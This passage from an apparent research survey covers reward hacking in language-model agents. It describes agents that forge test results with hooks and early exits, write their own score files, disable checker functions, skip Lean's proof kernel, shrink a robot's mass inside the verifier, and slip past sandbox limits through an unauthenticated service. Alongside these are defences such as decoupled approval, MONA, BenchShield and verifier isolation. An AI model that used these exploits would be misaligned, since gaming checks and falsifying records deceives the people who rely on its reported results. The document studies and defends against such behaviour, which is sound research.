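Agents could also pick up the hack from a plan. Llama-3.3-70B almost never copied a hack from code, but it hacked on 16% of problems when the source agent that used hooks wrote a plan for it, and on 41% when both agents could also revise their work after a failure. With an honest planner, no target hacked on more than about 1% of problems.

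As in ACES, nobody retrained the receiving models, and the habit spread through the examples. Whether it keeps spreading after the original source leaves depends on how many honest programs compete with the hacks. Hu and colleagues derive a condition for this:

- Let x be the small share of hacks among the passing programs, and let each new agent see k of these programs. The chance that it sees one hack is about kx.
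- Let θ be the probability that an agent copies a hack after seeing one. It then produces a hack with a probability of about kxθ.
- Let u be the probability that it writes an honest passing program. The share of hacks in the next round is then about kθx/u.

The share grows if kθ/u is greater than 1. With five references and a 10% chance of copying, kθ/u is about 0.56 on easy problems that agents solve 90% of the time, so the hack dies out. On hard problems that they solve 30% of the time, it is about 1.67, so the hack spreads. The calculation assumes that agents never hack without having seen a hack.

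Some chains of agents on hard problems did behave this way. In a chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, the early exit became more common, and the comments justifying it became more frequent and more persuasive. The researchers then gave the sixth agent's programs to other models as references. After a failed first attempt, Qwen3-235B hacked in 83% of cases when given five of these programs, compared with 16% when given five from the original source. The sixth agent was also a stronger model than the source, so the comments may not explain the whole difference.

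Hacking also affected how the teams divided their work. Several coordinating agents assigned more tasks to the agent that hacked than to an honest version of it, because its record of passed tests looked better. When another agent combined several submissions into one, the hack sometimes survived if no honest program had passed, but almost never if one had.

Hu and colleagues tested two forms of code review. Asking the coder to check its own work reduced hacking for every model tested. Having a separate reviewer accept or reject each program blocked most hacks, but even the strictest reviewers rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers also let more hacks through when they could see that a program had passed the weak scorer, so designers should hide that result from them.

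### How much depends on the set-up

All of these experiments made cheating easy. Denison and colleagues built tasks that rewarded it, and Hu and colleagues used a scorer with known flaws. In Anthropic's two later studies, the researchers took environments from real training but chose them because they were hackable. The studies therefore show what can happen when training rewards false records, but not how often ordinary training does so.

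Training environments used in practice can encourage misaligned behaviour. In a 2026 assessment of security incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its checks before release had not revealed how severe the misalignment was, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage it.

The tampering rate in Denison's experiment was also very low, but a low rate matters more in training than in a single test. At one in 730, a million training episodes would contain nearly 1,400 cases of tampering. If these earned high rewards, the algorithm would make tampering more common. This can happen quickly when the exploit is easy. In Jose and Stastny's runs, training lasted only 24 steps, and by the end the models that learned to hack did so almost every time.

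The hints are a more serious limitation. When a prompt or document describes an exploit, the experiment shows that a model will use it, but not that the model would have found it. This hardly matters any more for capable models, since GPT-5 cheated in ImpossibleBench by using an object that compares equal to everything, without being told to.

But hints might also affect what else the model learns. Grouping several exploits under the name "reward hacking" could connect them to what the model has read about misbehaving AI. GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 found their exploits without such hints and showed almost no wider misbehaviour. Those experiments also used different models and tasks, so the hints may not explain the difference. A fairer comparison would be to train the same model twice on the same tasks, once with hints and once without, until both versions hacked equally often.

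## Why an optimizer learns to alter the record, and training methods that remove the incentive

Whether an agent gains by writing a false record depends on how its actions can affect its reward. Everitt and colleagues examined this in their work on reward tampering, using causal influence diagrams. In these diagrams, square nodes stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximizes, and round nodes for everything else. Solid arrows show what can influence what, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it makes each decision.

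The courier that keeps its own log has two paths from its actions to its points:

- action → parcels delivered → log → points
- action → log → points

The designer considered only the first path, but the second takes two seconds. Having the doors record the log removes the second path.

### When a false record can pay

An agent has an incentive to change something if it can and if doing so would raise its reward. On a diagram, this incentive is possible only for nodes on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to a reward. The courier's log lies on such a path. The weather doesn't, because the courier can't change it, and the colour of the depot walls doesn't, because it has no effect on points.

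This test can rule out an incentive but can't prove that there is one, because an arrow from the log to the points only means that the log may affect the points. If the formula gave the same number of points whatever the log contained, the courier would have no reason to falsify the log.

Some records affect the reward only through the agent's own decisions. Suppose the courier can redraw its map, which affects its points only through the route it chooses. A false map would send it the wrong way, so its only reason to change the map is to make it more accurate. An agent therefore has a reason to falsify the log that determines its score, but not the notes it uses to make decisions.

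In the tomato-watering gridworld, the agent's actions are meant to affect the plants, which determine what the agent sees, which in turn determines its reward. The bucket lets the agent change what it sees directly, by making every plant look watered. At every step, the agent gets a point for each plant that looks watered, and each plant has a 3% chance of drying out. With ten plants, one dries out about every three steps, so an honest agent has to keep walking and still loses some points. An agent that stays under the bucket gets all ten points at every step. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which revisits these gridworlds with language models, classifies this one as tampering.

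In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a more general version, the "delusion box", which an agent can put between itself and the world to control everything it observes, including the observations that determine its reward. According to Leike and colleagues, Ring and Orseau showed that any reinforcement-learning agent is vulnerable to it. As with the courier's own log, the best available score no longer depends on what happens in the outside world.

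Falsifying the record can also hurt the agent. If the agent shares its observations with the reward function, falsifying them blinds the agent too, and it may need to see in order to keep earning reward. The agent under the bucket only had to stand still, and the hallucinating NetHack agent only had to stay near a monster, so neither lost much. If the reward function has a separate camera, the agent can falsify that camera's picture and still see for itself. A separate camera therefore strengthens the incentive to tamper unless the agent can't reach it.

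### Changing the function or changing its input

The agent can tamper with the reward function (action → reward function → reward) or with its input (action → observation → reward). Designers could try to block both paths by isolating the scorer, but Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation to hold indefinitely as agents become more capable. They looked for agents that would have no reason to use either path even if it were open.

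They illustrate function tampering with a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds only, but the reward function starts out rewarding rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two switches that set the values of rocks and diamonds to +1 or −1. Four kinds of agent behave differently here:

| How the agent judges a plan | What it does |
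|---|---|
| By the rewards it will actually receive | Sets both values to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| By its current function, allowing for later changes to that function | Avoids the user and the switches, and collects rocks |
| By its current function, ignoring later changes | Leaves the switches alone, doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds |
| By its best estimate of what the user wants | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

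The first row is ordinary reinforcement learning. This agent receives 3 points per step with one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, compared with 1 point with the diamond alone.

The next two agents use a remedy that Schmidhuber proposed in 2007 for programs that can rewrite their own code. Let S_t be the state of the world and Θ_t the version of the reward function in force at time t. An ordinary agent maximizes the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t), so it can gain by changing Θ_t. At time k, the modified agent maximizes the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k). It judges every future state by the version in force at time k, which it can no longer change.

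This agent may still resist correction. If it takes into account that visiting the user will make it collect diamonds later, it will avoid the user, because its current reward function doesn't reward diamonds. To prevent this, the designer can make it plan as if its current function will never change. The choice depends on whether the designer is more worried about accidental changes to the function or about being unable to correct the agent.

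Both versions assume that the function affects the world only through what the agent does, and that it scores states of the world and not the function itself. The first assumption fails if, for example, other people can read the function, because the agent might then change it to persuade them that it will cooperate.

The last agent treats the user's wishes as an unknown fact and the user's corrections as evidence, so falsifying the corrections would only mislead it. But the designer has to specify how the corrections relate to what the user wants, and if the designer gets this wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction. The agent may also seek evidence too aggressively, for example by interrogating the user. A variant avoids the first problem by having the agent predict which function it would have received if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, and then maximize that function.

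None of this prevents input tampering. An agent that tapes pictures of diamonds to its camera lens doesn't change the reward function, so the current function will reward the pictures just as a later one would.

Designers can counter input tampering by calculating the reward from the whole history of actions and observations, which would show that the agent fetched the pictures. A suitable reward function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task, because the function can reward the agent only for following that policy exactly. However, a designer who could write such a function could usually just program the policy.

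In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed instead basing the reward on the agent's own estimate of the state of the world. An agent under the bucket sees only watered plants. But if it has learned to predict what it will see after it takes the bucket off, its estimate has to keep track of the dry plants, so putting the bucket on doesn't raise a reward based on that estimate.

This works only if the observations sometimes reveal the plants' true condition. If the bucket never came off, the agent could predict its observations perfectly without tracking the plants. The reward function also has to read the estimate correctly. One predictive model might represent 90% confidence that a plant is dry as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9), so replacing the first model with the second could reverse what the function rewards.

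Everitt and colleagues worked out which incentives each remedy removes and under which assumptions, but left practical algorithms and experiments to later work. Their conclusions therefore depend on the diagrams being accurate, and a designer who leaves out an arrow will wrongly rule out an incentive.

### Checking one place from another

The earlier result on corrupted rewards showed that if corruption can take any form, no agent can do well in every world. Ordinary reinforcement learning is so vulnerable partly because the agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state. When the shower short-circuits the robot's sensor, the robot reads a reward of 1, and nothing it experiences elsewhere contradicts that reading.

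Everitt and colleagues considered decoupled feedback, where an agent in one state can learn the reward of another state. Human feedback often works like this. For example, a person can tell a robot that is in the kitchen that standing in the shower is useless, and a story can describe situations the robot has never been in.

Suppose at most one room corrupts what the robot observes, and the robot can ask about the shower from three rooms:

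| Where the robot is | Reward it observes for the shower |
|---|---|
| Shower | 1 |
| Kitchen | 0 |
| Hall | 0 |

If the true reward were 1, both the kitchen and the hall would have to be corrupt, so the true reward must be 0. In general, if at most q states are corrupt, a majority vote gives a state's true reward whenever the agent can observe that state's reward from more than 2q states. One observation is enough if it comes from a state the designers have made safe. If one of these conditions holds for every state, and the agent can travel between all of them, it can learn all the true rewards in finite expected time. If the agent aims for true reward, its average regret per step then falls to zero.

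The vote works only if the errors depend on where the agent is and most places give correct readings. If the robot permanently breaks its sensor in the shower, it carries the fault into the kitchen and the hall, and all three readings may be wrong. Similarly, using three scorers doesn't help if they all read the same file and the agent can edit it. Without a limit on corruption, decoupled feedback doesn't help either, because an agent can't distinguish a world with no corruption from one where the feedback from every state is wrong in the same way.

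### Why decoupled approval cancels the false points

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues turned this idea into a training method. A supervisor scores how good an action is, taking its later consequences into account. This score, called approval, replaces a reward for what has happened. The agent then only has to choose the action with the highest approval at each step.

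Approval alone doesn't stop tampering. If an action changes the feedback as it arrives, the agent receives false approval for that action and learns to repeat it. Uesato and colleagues separated the action taken from the action rated. At each step, their method draws two actions independently from the agent's policy. The agent carries out the first, a, and the supervisor rates the second, b. Training then makes b more or less likely depending on the rating.

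Suppose working has an approval of 1, while tampering has an approval of 0 but adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives. An ordinary agent receives 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. The decoupled agent receives:

| Action carried out | Supervisor rates working | Supervisor rates tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 0 |
| Tamper | 11 | 10 |
| Average, if it does each half the time | 6 | 5 |

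Tampering raises both ratings equally, so working stays ahead by 1, which is the true difference.

The general argument takes only a few lines. Let π(b) be the probability that the policy chooses b in the current state, A(b) the true approval of b, and c(a) the false amount that carrying out a adds. A policy-gradient method, a common form of reinforcement learning, changes the policy's parameters in proportion to the feedback times ∇log π(b), the direction that makes b more likely. The average change is:

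E[(A(b) + c(a)) ∇log π(b)] = E[A(b) ∇log π(b)] + E[c(a)] × E[∇log π(b)]

The last term splits into a product because a and b are independent. Its second factor is the sum over all actions of π(b) ∇log π(b), which equals the sum of ∇π(b). This is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. The average update is therefore the same as if nobody had tampered, however large the false amount is. The false points still add noise to individual updates, so training may take longer.

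This works even if the supervisor doesn't recognise tampering, as long as the amount that tampering adds to the rating doesn't depend on which action is being rated. Uesato and colleagues think this condition is too strong for many real settings.

An agent could break it by changing only the rating of tampering itself, say to 20. If the agent tampers in a share p of steps, tampering gets an average rating of 20p, while working still gets 1. Tampering is therefore rated higher once p exceeds 5%. An agent that rarely tampers at first would still learn to work, which fits the researchers' suspicion that weaker guarantees are possible when such actions are rare.

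Suppose tampering overwrites every rating with 10. This adds 9 to the rating for working and 10 to the rating for tampering, so it also breaks the condition. But working then averages (1 − p) + 10p and tampering averages 10p, so working stays ahead unless the agent tampers at every step.

Forged test results in coding tasks are harder to handle. Suppose the agent writes two programs, runs one, and submits the other for rating. If the supervisor runs the second program to rate it, a hook inside that program can falsify its result, so the method gives no protection. The supervisor would have to judge the program by reading it, or run it somewhere it can't alter the result. Rating an action that nobody has carried out is also harder in general, because the supervisor has to predict its consequences.

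### Tampering with blocks in REALab

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world where the distance between two blocks represents the feedback. The agent can change this distance by pushing or throwing a block. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. The agent can open the door by standing on a sensor, but taking the large apple ends the episode, so it should collect the small ones first.

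The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10. These are the results for policy-gradient methods and for Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action:

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
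| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary learning from true rewards, which the blocks can't affect | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate is roughly the rate of accidental disturbance. The policy-gradient version of decoupled approval had the same rate. Each figure averages only two runs, but for every method except ordinary reinforcement learning, the rates varied by less than 3% between runs, so the drop from 18% to 6% is probably real.

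Most of the improvement over ordinary learning came from approval and one-step optimization, before decoupling was added. This comparison somewhat favors the approval methods, because their simulated supervisor was a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards, and ordinary learning had no such help. The fairest test of decoupling compares the two approval methods, which had the same supervisor.

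The detector missed no tampering by an ordinary agent that it hadn't been trained on. But when the researchers used it as a penalty while training an agent, that agent learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time, and it tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes. A detector that is accurate on existing agents may therefore fail against an agent trained to avoid it.

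The Q-learning version needed a correction because its policy changes during training. When the policy favours tampering, the agent tampers and asks about tampering more often. Across training, questions about tampering therefore coincide with false high ratings, even though the agent chooses the action it takes and the action it asks about independently at each step. The correction gives more weight to questions the agent rarely asks. In a two-action test, Q-learning with the correction strongly favoured the right action in 98% of runs, compared with 15% without the correction and none without decoupling.

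In a second REALab task, ordinary learning tampered in 68% of episodes, while every approval method tampered in 1% to 3%, with or without decoupling. The simulated supervisor in that task had learned to avoid tampering, which may have been enough to keep the rates low. *REALab* (2020) also acknowledges that the blocks have less to do with the agent's task than human supervisors would in the real world, which makes tampering less likely in the simulation. Low tampering rates in REALab are therefore weaker evidence that a method is safe than high rates are that it is dangerous.

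### MONA: rewarding one step at a time

In REALab, the approval agents without decoupling tampered only when they came across the blocks on their way to something else. They had no reason to seek out the blocks, because training never rewarded an action for what it made possible later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind developed this aspect of approval training in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

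Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its immediate reward plus the rewards expected to follow. MONA credits it only with the immediate reward and the supervisor's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent therefore has no incentive to falsify a record in one step to earn more reward in a later one, but it still has an incentive to mislead the supervisor about the current step.

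The sensor experiment is another grid with boxes. The agent gets 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the agent should score only once. But if the agent pushes a box in front of the camera, it can put both boxes in the hole. The second box raises its score if the detour takes fewer than 100 extra steps.

An agent that optimized over many steps learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent didn't. Farquhar and colleagues also varied how far ahead the agent optimized and how accurate the approval was. Agents that looked further ahead were more likely to block the camera, but with noisier approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, at some intermediate setting the agent did the task without blocking the camera. However, the researchers calculated the approval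 from a policy that already did the task properly, so the experiment doesn't show how well a human supervisor would do.

### Trials on a language model

Farquhar and colleagues also tested MONA with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on two tasks, each with two steps. By contrast, Uesato and colleagues used agents in REALab and small abstract worlds, and Everitt and colleagues illustrated their remedies for reward tampering with gridworlds.

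In the first task, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. Another language model rated the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced correct tests that all had the same answer, so a trivial program could pass them. The measured reward was high, but the programs did badly on tests the researchers had held back. MONA produced better programs, with a lower measured reward.

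MONA worked here because it gave the model no credit in the first step for making the second step easier. But the model could still have written a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. MONA doesn't prevent this hack because it takes only one step.

In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to encode nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, so the same finances sounded worse for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model didn't do this, and scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

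Hacking returned when the researchers instead based approval for the summary on a loan decision made by a fixed copy of the model. The model being trained learned to influence that copy through the summary's tone. The approval therefore has to reflect whether a plan looks good to the supervisor, and must not depend on how the plan turns out.

This is also the main drawback of MONA. A model can't learn from its results that a strategy works if the supervisor doesn't see why it would. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA would probably never find a move like AlphaGo's move 37. In January 2025 they advised against using it on current systems, where they thought better monitoring would be enough.

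MONA's protection against reward hacking by a coding agent depends on what counts as a step. If the whole submission is one step, writing a file that falsifies the test results is a one-step hack, which MONA does not prevent. If each command is a step, writing the file gets no reward from the false pass that follows, but the supervisor has to judge every command. Farquhar and colleagues suggest making each step as large as the supervisor can evaluate accurately.

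## Classes of flaw and the designs that close them

In each of these cases, the designer assumed something about where a record came from, and the assumption turned out to be false:

| Case | What the rule read | Who could write it | What the designer assumed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko's H59 | The list of discoverers on a conjecture | Any heuristic | Heuristics list only real discoverers | Code that the heuristics couldn't change |
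| Prisoner's Dilemma tournament | Entry names | Any entrant | Entries compete independently | A contest with one entry per person |
| NetHack's Oracle task | A symbol on the screen | The game, while the agent hallucinates | The symbol matches the creature | A check that the agent is sober |
| Minecraft crafting table | The inventory | The recipe book, through a glitch | An item in the inventory is real | Training from a model that could already use real tables |
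| ACES puzzles | Comments listing skills | The puzzle generator | The comments match the code | Hiding the generator's description from the labeller |
| Chess against Stockfish | A file with the position | The agent | Only legal moves change the file | None tested; a server could keep the board |
| SWE-bench Verified | The test log | The patch, through the testing tool | The log shows what the tests found | A ban on certain files, which BenchJack got round |
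| FrontierSWE | A score file | The agent | Only the verifier writes the file | Deleting old score files, which failed if the tests crashed first |
| GPU kernel timing | A timer | The submitted program | The timer waits for the chip to finish | Timing from a separate process |

Sorting these and the other cases by the change that would have stopped them gives seven classes of flaw:

- **Self-declared identity or authorship.** The agent states who it is or what it made, as H59 did. Some other component should supply the name.
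- **A display read in place of the underlying state.** The screen shows an Oracle that isn't there. The scorer should read the game's own record.
- **A claim read in place of the work.** A comment lists skills, or a report gives an accuracy that nobody measured. The scorer should ignore the claim and examine the work.
- **Scorer state the agent can edit.** The agent changes the chess position or the score file directly. The scorer should keep its own copy out of reach.
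- **A result produced in the agent's environment.** The agent can't edit the test log, but its code runs beside the program that writes it. The scorer should produce the result where that code can't interfere.
- **A failure counted as success.** Terminal-Bench accepted an empty list of test results as a pass. A missing result should earn nothing.
- **A genuine record that doesn't show the agent did the task.** The boat really enters the arrow tile, and the copied answer really is correct. Protecting the record doesn't help here, so the designer has to change the rule or the task.

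BenchJack sorts flaws into eight classes by where they occur in the software. This is more useful for searching a benchmark's code, but sorting flaws by how to repair them is more useful for designing a new scoring rule.

A single task can have several flaws. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent has to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Agents found three ways to pass without doing so: installing empty packages with the required names, starting a dummy process with the display server's name, and replacing the program that reports resolutions with a script that printed the three expected lines. Fixing any one of these flaws leaves the other two.

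### BenchShield's seven requirements

Flaws can also combine, as the writable score file and the crash did in FrontierSWE. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) therefore follows the whole path from the start of a run to the score and divides it into six stages: setup, the agent's work, the handoff, scoring, collection of the score, and release of logs or feedback. The handoff is the declared point where the agent's work passes to the component that scores it.

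They derived seven requirements, which they call integrity dimensions, from known exploits. Two exploits belong to the same dimension if they cross the same boundary and need the same evidence and repair:

| Dimension | Requirement | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| I1: observation | The agent can't see protected data | It downloads the hidden answers |
| I2: authority | The agent can't control anything that belongs to the scorer | It edits the chess position |
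| I3: handoff | Only declared files pass from the agent to the scorer | An extra configuration file reaches the tests |
| I4: reward provenance | The score comes from the scorer's own output | The agent writes the score file |
| I5: failure handling | Crashes, timeouts and malformed output earn nothing | An empty list of results counts as a pass |
| I6: release and reset | Logs, feedback and leftover files reveal nothing protected and don't affect later runs | The agent finds results from an earlier run |
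| I7: semantic adequacy | What the scorer accepts shows that the agent did the task | The boat scores by moving back and forth |

Provenance is the record of which component produced a piece of data and who could have changed it since. A system can check the first six dimensions from these records, because those dimensions concern who read, wrote or passed on data. The seventh depends on what the task means, so BenchShield leaves it to human or model reviewers.

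The researchers checked a simplified model of the six stages with a program that explores every state the model can reach. Safe configurations never reached a forbidden state, and switching off a protection should produce an example of the resulting exploit. They also required at least one honest route to the reward, because a system that rejected every run would satisfy all the other rules. These checks test the model's logic but don't show that a particular benchmark's software follows it.

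### Tracing the agent's influence

BenchShield looks for flaws with taint analysis, a method from computer security. It works roughly as follows:

1. Mark everything the agent controls. Use separate marks for protected information, failures and data left over from earlier runs.
2. Follow each mark through every operation that could pass it on, such as copying a file or running a program.
3. Report a path if a mark reaches somewhere it shouldn't, such as the score.

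In SWE-bench Verified, a patch can affect the score through the configuration file, then the testing tool, then the log. The patch goes through the permitted handoff but stays marked as untrusted, because permission to submit a file doesn't make its contents trustworthy.

A path shows only that cheating is possible. In one Terminal-Bench 3 task, the agent has to work out which billing records belong to the same customer. One agent did this from the records, while another downloaded the hidden labels and converted them to the required format. Both received full reward. BenchShield therefore also records what happens during a run, including which files reach the scorer and where the score comes from.

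It gives one of four verdicts: no violation found, a possible route that the agent apparently didn't use, an attempted or actual violation, or inconclusive evidence. In a test on 144 runs, it reached a verdict on 126 and was correct on 121 of them. It classed none of the 60 deliberate exploits as clean, but it wrongly reported a violation in 3 of 50 honest runs on vulnerable tasks.

A language model that saw only the task, the agent's transcript and the result was right about 36% of the time on a sample of 40 runs. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence that transcripts contain too little information, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a coin toss would be right half the time. The model probably used a different definition of reward hacking from the people who labelled the runs. The monitors in ImpossibleBench, which also read transcripts, did considerably better.

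Before a run, BenchShield found 77–100% of the complete exploit paths that reviewers had identified, depending on the benchmark, while BenchJack found 23–94%. These figures combine five attempts by each system. The comparison somewhat favours BenchShield, because BenchJack ran without its exploit-writing stage and the researchers had to translate its findings into their own categories.

### 314 hacks in 456 selected runs

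The researchers identified these exploit paths by reviewing 456 runs from three public benchmarks. Three people labelled each run independently, then settled their disagreements. They found reward hacking in 314 runs, or 69%.

This is not the rate at which agents hack, because the researchers selected the 456 runs from a pool of more than 31,000, and some of the exploits came from agents asked to find one. The 314 runs make up about 1% of the pool, and nobody has reviewed the rest in the same way. Of the 456 selected runs, 383 came from a single benchmark, Terminal-Bench 3.

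The collection is better evidence of how exploits work. The 314 runs contained 419 separate exploits, and in at least 106 of these, the agent started with one kind of flaw and reached the score through another. In the most common combination, with 24 cases, the agent gained control of something that belonged to the scorer and then used it to supply the score. In another 21, the agent used that control to turn a failure into a pass.

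The median first attempt to exploit a flaw came 60% of the way through a run, after the agent had done some legitimate work. The flaws were usually there from the start, so a designer can find many of them before any agent runs. But the designer has to record the whole run to know whether the agent exploited one.

### What isolation removes

The most obvious defence is to score the work somewhere else. Zheng and colleagues estimated how much this and five other protections would have helped if a designer had used each one alone. They counted a task package as repaired on a dimension only if the protection would have stopped every recorded exploit of that kind:

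| Protection | Exposed packages repaired |
|---|---|
| Separate environment for the verifier | 82–95% on each of I1, I2, I3 and I4 |
| Verifier's files hidden until scoring | Most of the improvement on I1 from a separate verifier |
| Task files read-only | A third on I2 |
| Agent without administrator rights | About half on I1 and I2 |
| Restrictions on operating-system calls | 2% |
| No network access | 2% |

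None of the six affected I5 or I7. A separate verifier can still treat a crash as a pass or accept a correct answer that the agent copied.

Read-only files protect less than one might expect because the agent can change the software around them. For example, it can alter a library that the tests import. The figure for blocking the network is low because most of the exploits in this collection were local. Blocking the network would matter much more for a benchmark whose answers are online.

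The estimates come from past exploits, and the researchers did not rerun the agents with the protections in place. An agent blocked from one exploit may look for another, so the real benefit is probably smaller than estimated.

Zeng and colleagues did run new attacks. They moved scoring into a separate sandbox and transferred only files on a list, which they built by running a reference solution and recording what it changed. A weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then attacked each verifier and repaired it, for up to 15 rounds. Finally, stronger models tried to get full marks without doing the tasks. These are the results per attempt for Claude Opus 5 on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks:

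| Environment | Attacks that succeeded, verifier's code hidden | Attacks that succeeded, verifier's code visible | Success rate when solving the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Separate verifier | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Separate verifier after repairs | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

Separation stopped more than half of the successful attacks when the agent couldn't read the verifier's code, but almost none when it could. This matters because many benchmarks publish their code. On 53 KernelBench tasks, the separation included timing in another process. When Claude Opus 5 didn't have the code, separation reduced its attack success rate from 93.1% to 3.1%, and the repairs then reduced it to zero. When it had the code, its attacks still succeeded in 81.1% of attempts after all the repairs. So a low attack success rate for an agent that can't see the verifier may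 depend mainly on keeping the verifier secret.

One Terminal-Bench task, which asks the agent to fix a bug in an astronomy library, shows why one round of repairs isn't enough. At first, the agent submitted the whole project folder, so it could replace the real tests with its own. The fixer limited the submission to one source file and added new tests. The attacker then disabled the function those tests used to compare numbers. The fixer wrote a replacement, which the attacker overwrote. Later attacks skipped tests or ended the program early. Claude Opus 5 failed in all three attempts on the final version.

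Repairs can also block honest solutions. The researchers checked each repair by, among other things, replaying known solutions and having a fresh agent solve the task. When they left out these checks, the success rate for honest work fell to 71.2%. In one case, all 11 known solutions passed, but the fresh agent failed because its valid solution needed a file that the repaired task no longer transferred.

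*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a Xiaomi language model, describes a similar process for training environments, repeated until the attacking agent found no more exploits. As with BenchJack, a different attacker might find more. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, a stronger model with access to the verifier's code still succeeded most of the time.

### When the checker's settings travel with the work

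Isolation works only if the files that cross the boundary can't change how the scorer behaves. One BenchShield case involves Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A small part of Lean, the kernel, confirms that each proof establishes its theorem.

In this task, the agent submitted an invalid proof with a debugging option that makes Lean skip the kernel check. The verifier ran in its own environment, received the submission through the permitted handoff and rebuilt the project from scratch. But the option was in the source code, so the rebuild also skipped the check, and the agent received full reward.

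Banning this option would stop only this exploit, much as banning configuration files in SWE-bench stopped only one. A more general fix is for the verifier to use its own settings and run the kernel on the finished proof, whatever the submission contains.

An agent's program can also change the scorer's data while the scorer is running the program. In another task, an agent had to plan walking, jumping and running movements for a simulated robot. Its program included a function that found the verifier's description of the robot and reduced the mass of the robot's parts to almost nothing, so that nearly any movement could satisfy the physics checks. During its own run, the agent only edited its program. The verifier's process changed the description later, when it executed that program, so a log of which process wrote the file would not have identified the agent.

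Making the robot's description read-only for the submitted program would prevent this. More generally, the scorer can run the program in a third environment that contains only the program's inputs, then take back the outputs as plain text and compare them elsewhere. The stricter scorer in Hu and colleagues' experiment on spreading hacks worked roughly this way. This method is harder to use for tests that have to call many functions inside a project, which is one reason SWE-bench Verified was hard to repair.

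Data files can also contain code. Zheng and colleagues found several verifiers that loaded the agent's file in a format such as Python's pickle, which can run commands when a program opens the file. A plain list of numbers can't alter the program that reads it, though the numbers may still be wrong.

The software that runs the task also has to enforce the limits on what the agent can write. In one run, an agent couldn't write to the folder that held its graded output. It found that the service managing its sandbox accepted commands from inside the sandbox without a password, and it used the service to put a file in the folder. The verifier rejected the file, so the agent gained nothing, but the designer could not have found this flaw by reading the task, because the service wasn't part of it.

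### Names and signatures

The usual fix for identity flaws is to have the server assign the name. When a player logs in, the server links the session to an account and attaches that account's name to every message the session sends. The messages themselves have no name field, so the player has nothing to falsify. This prevents an agent from taking credit for others' work, but it doesn't stop one from registering under many names. Preventing that requires the checks on real participants or the sybilproof rules described earlier.

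A digital signature can protect a record that has to pass through something the agent controls. The component that makes the record signs it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed it and that nobody has changed it since.

A signature proves where a record came from, but not that the record is true. If the courier signs its own log, all 1,800 false entries will have valid signatures. If the doors sign each arrival instead, the courier can't invent one, but a door with a faulty sensor will sign a false one.

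The signing key also has to stay out of the agent's reach. A testing tool in the agent's container could sign its log, but an agent with administrator rights could copy the key or change the results before the tool signed them. The secret markers around Terminal-Bench's test output failed for a similar reason. An agent can also submit a genuine signed record twice, so each record needs a unique number that the scorer accepts only once.

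### When the scorer crashes

A scorer fails closed if it gives no credit after a crash, a timeout or malformed output. In FrontierSWE, for example, the outside program could record a zero before scoring starts and replace it only if the verifier finishes and returns a new result directly. A score file left by the agent would then have no effect.

Failing closed lowers honest agents' scores. If 2% of honest runs crash because of faulty equipment, their average score falls by 2%. But if crashes earn full marks, any agent that can cause one gets a perfect score. Designers can reduce the loss by recording crashes separately from failures and repeating the runs that crashed. They should repeat the whole run, keep only the last result, and limit the number of repeats. Otherwise, an agent could crash the scorer whenever its work was going badly to get another try.

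A reported score can differ from the reference score without any tampering. Atinafu and Cohen included control runs in which the agent changed nothing, and the two scores still differed in 7 of 120 runs with one model and 4 of 120 with the other. They labelled these runs inconclusive instead of counting them as tampering. The difference disappeared when they computed the score with protected outside code, because the agent's own figure no longer counted. This protection increased the median running time by 25–31% for agents that edited the code, but by only about 2% in the control runs.

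### Separating the task writer from the reward writer

A scoring rule can also be unreliable because of how its author wrote it. In *CUA-GYM*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used language models to create 32,112 training tasks for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Each task needs a starting state, an example of the finished state and a reward function that distinguishes the two.

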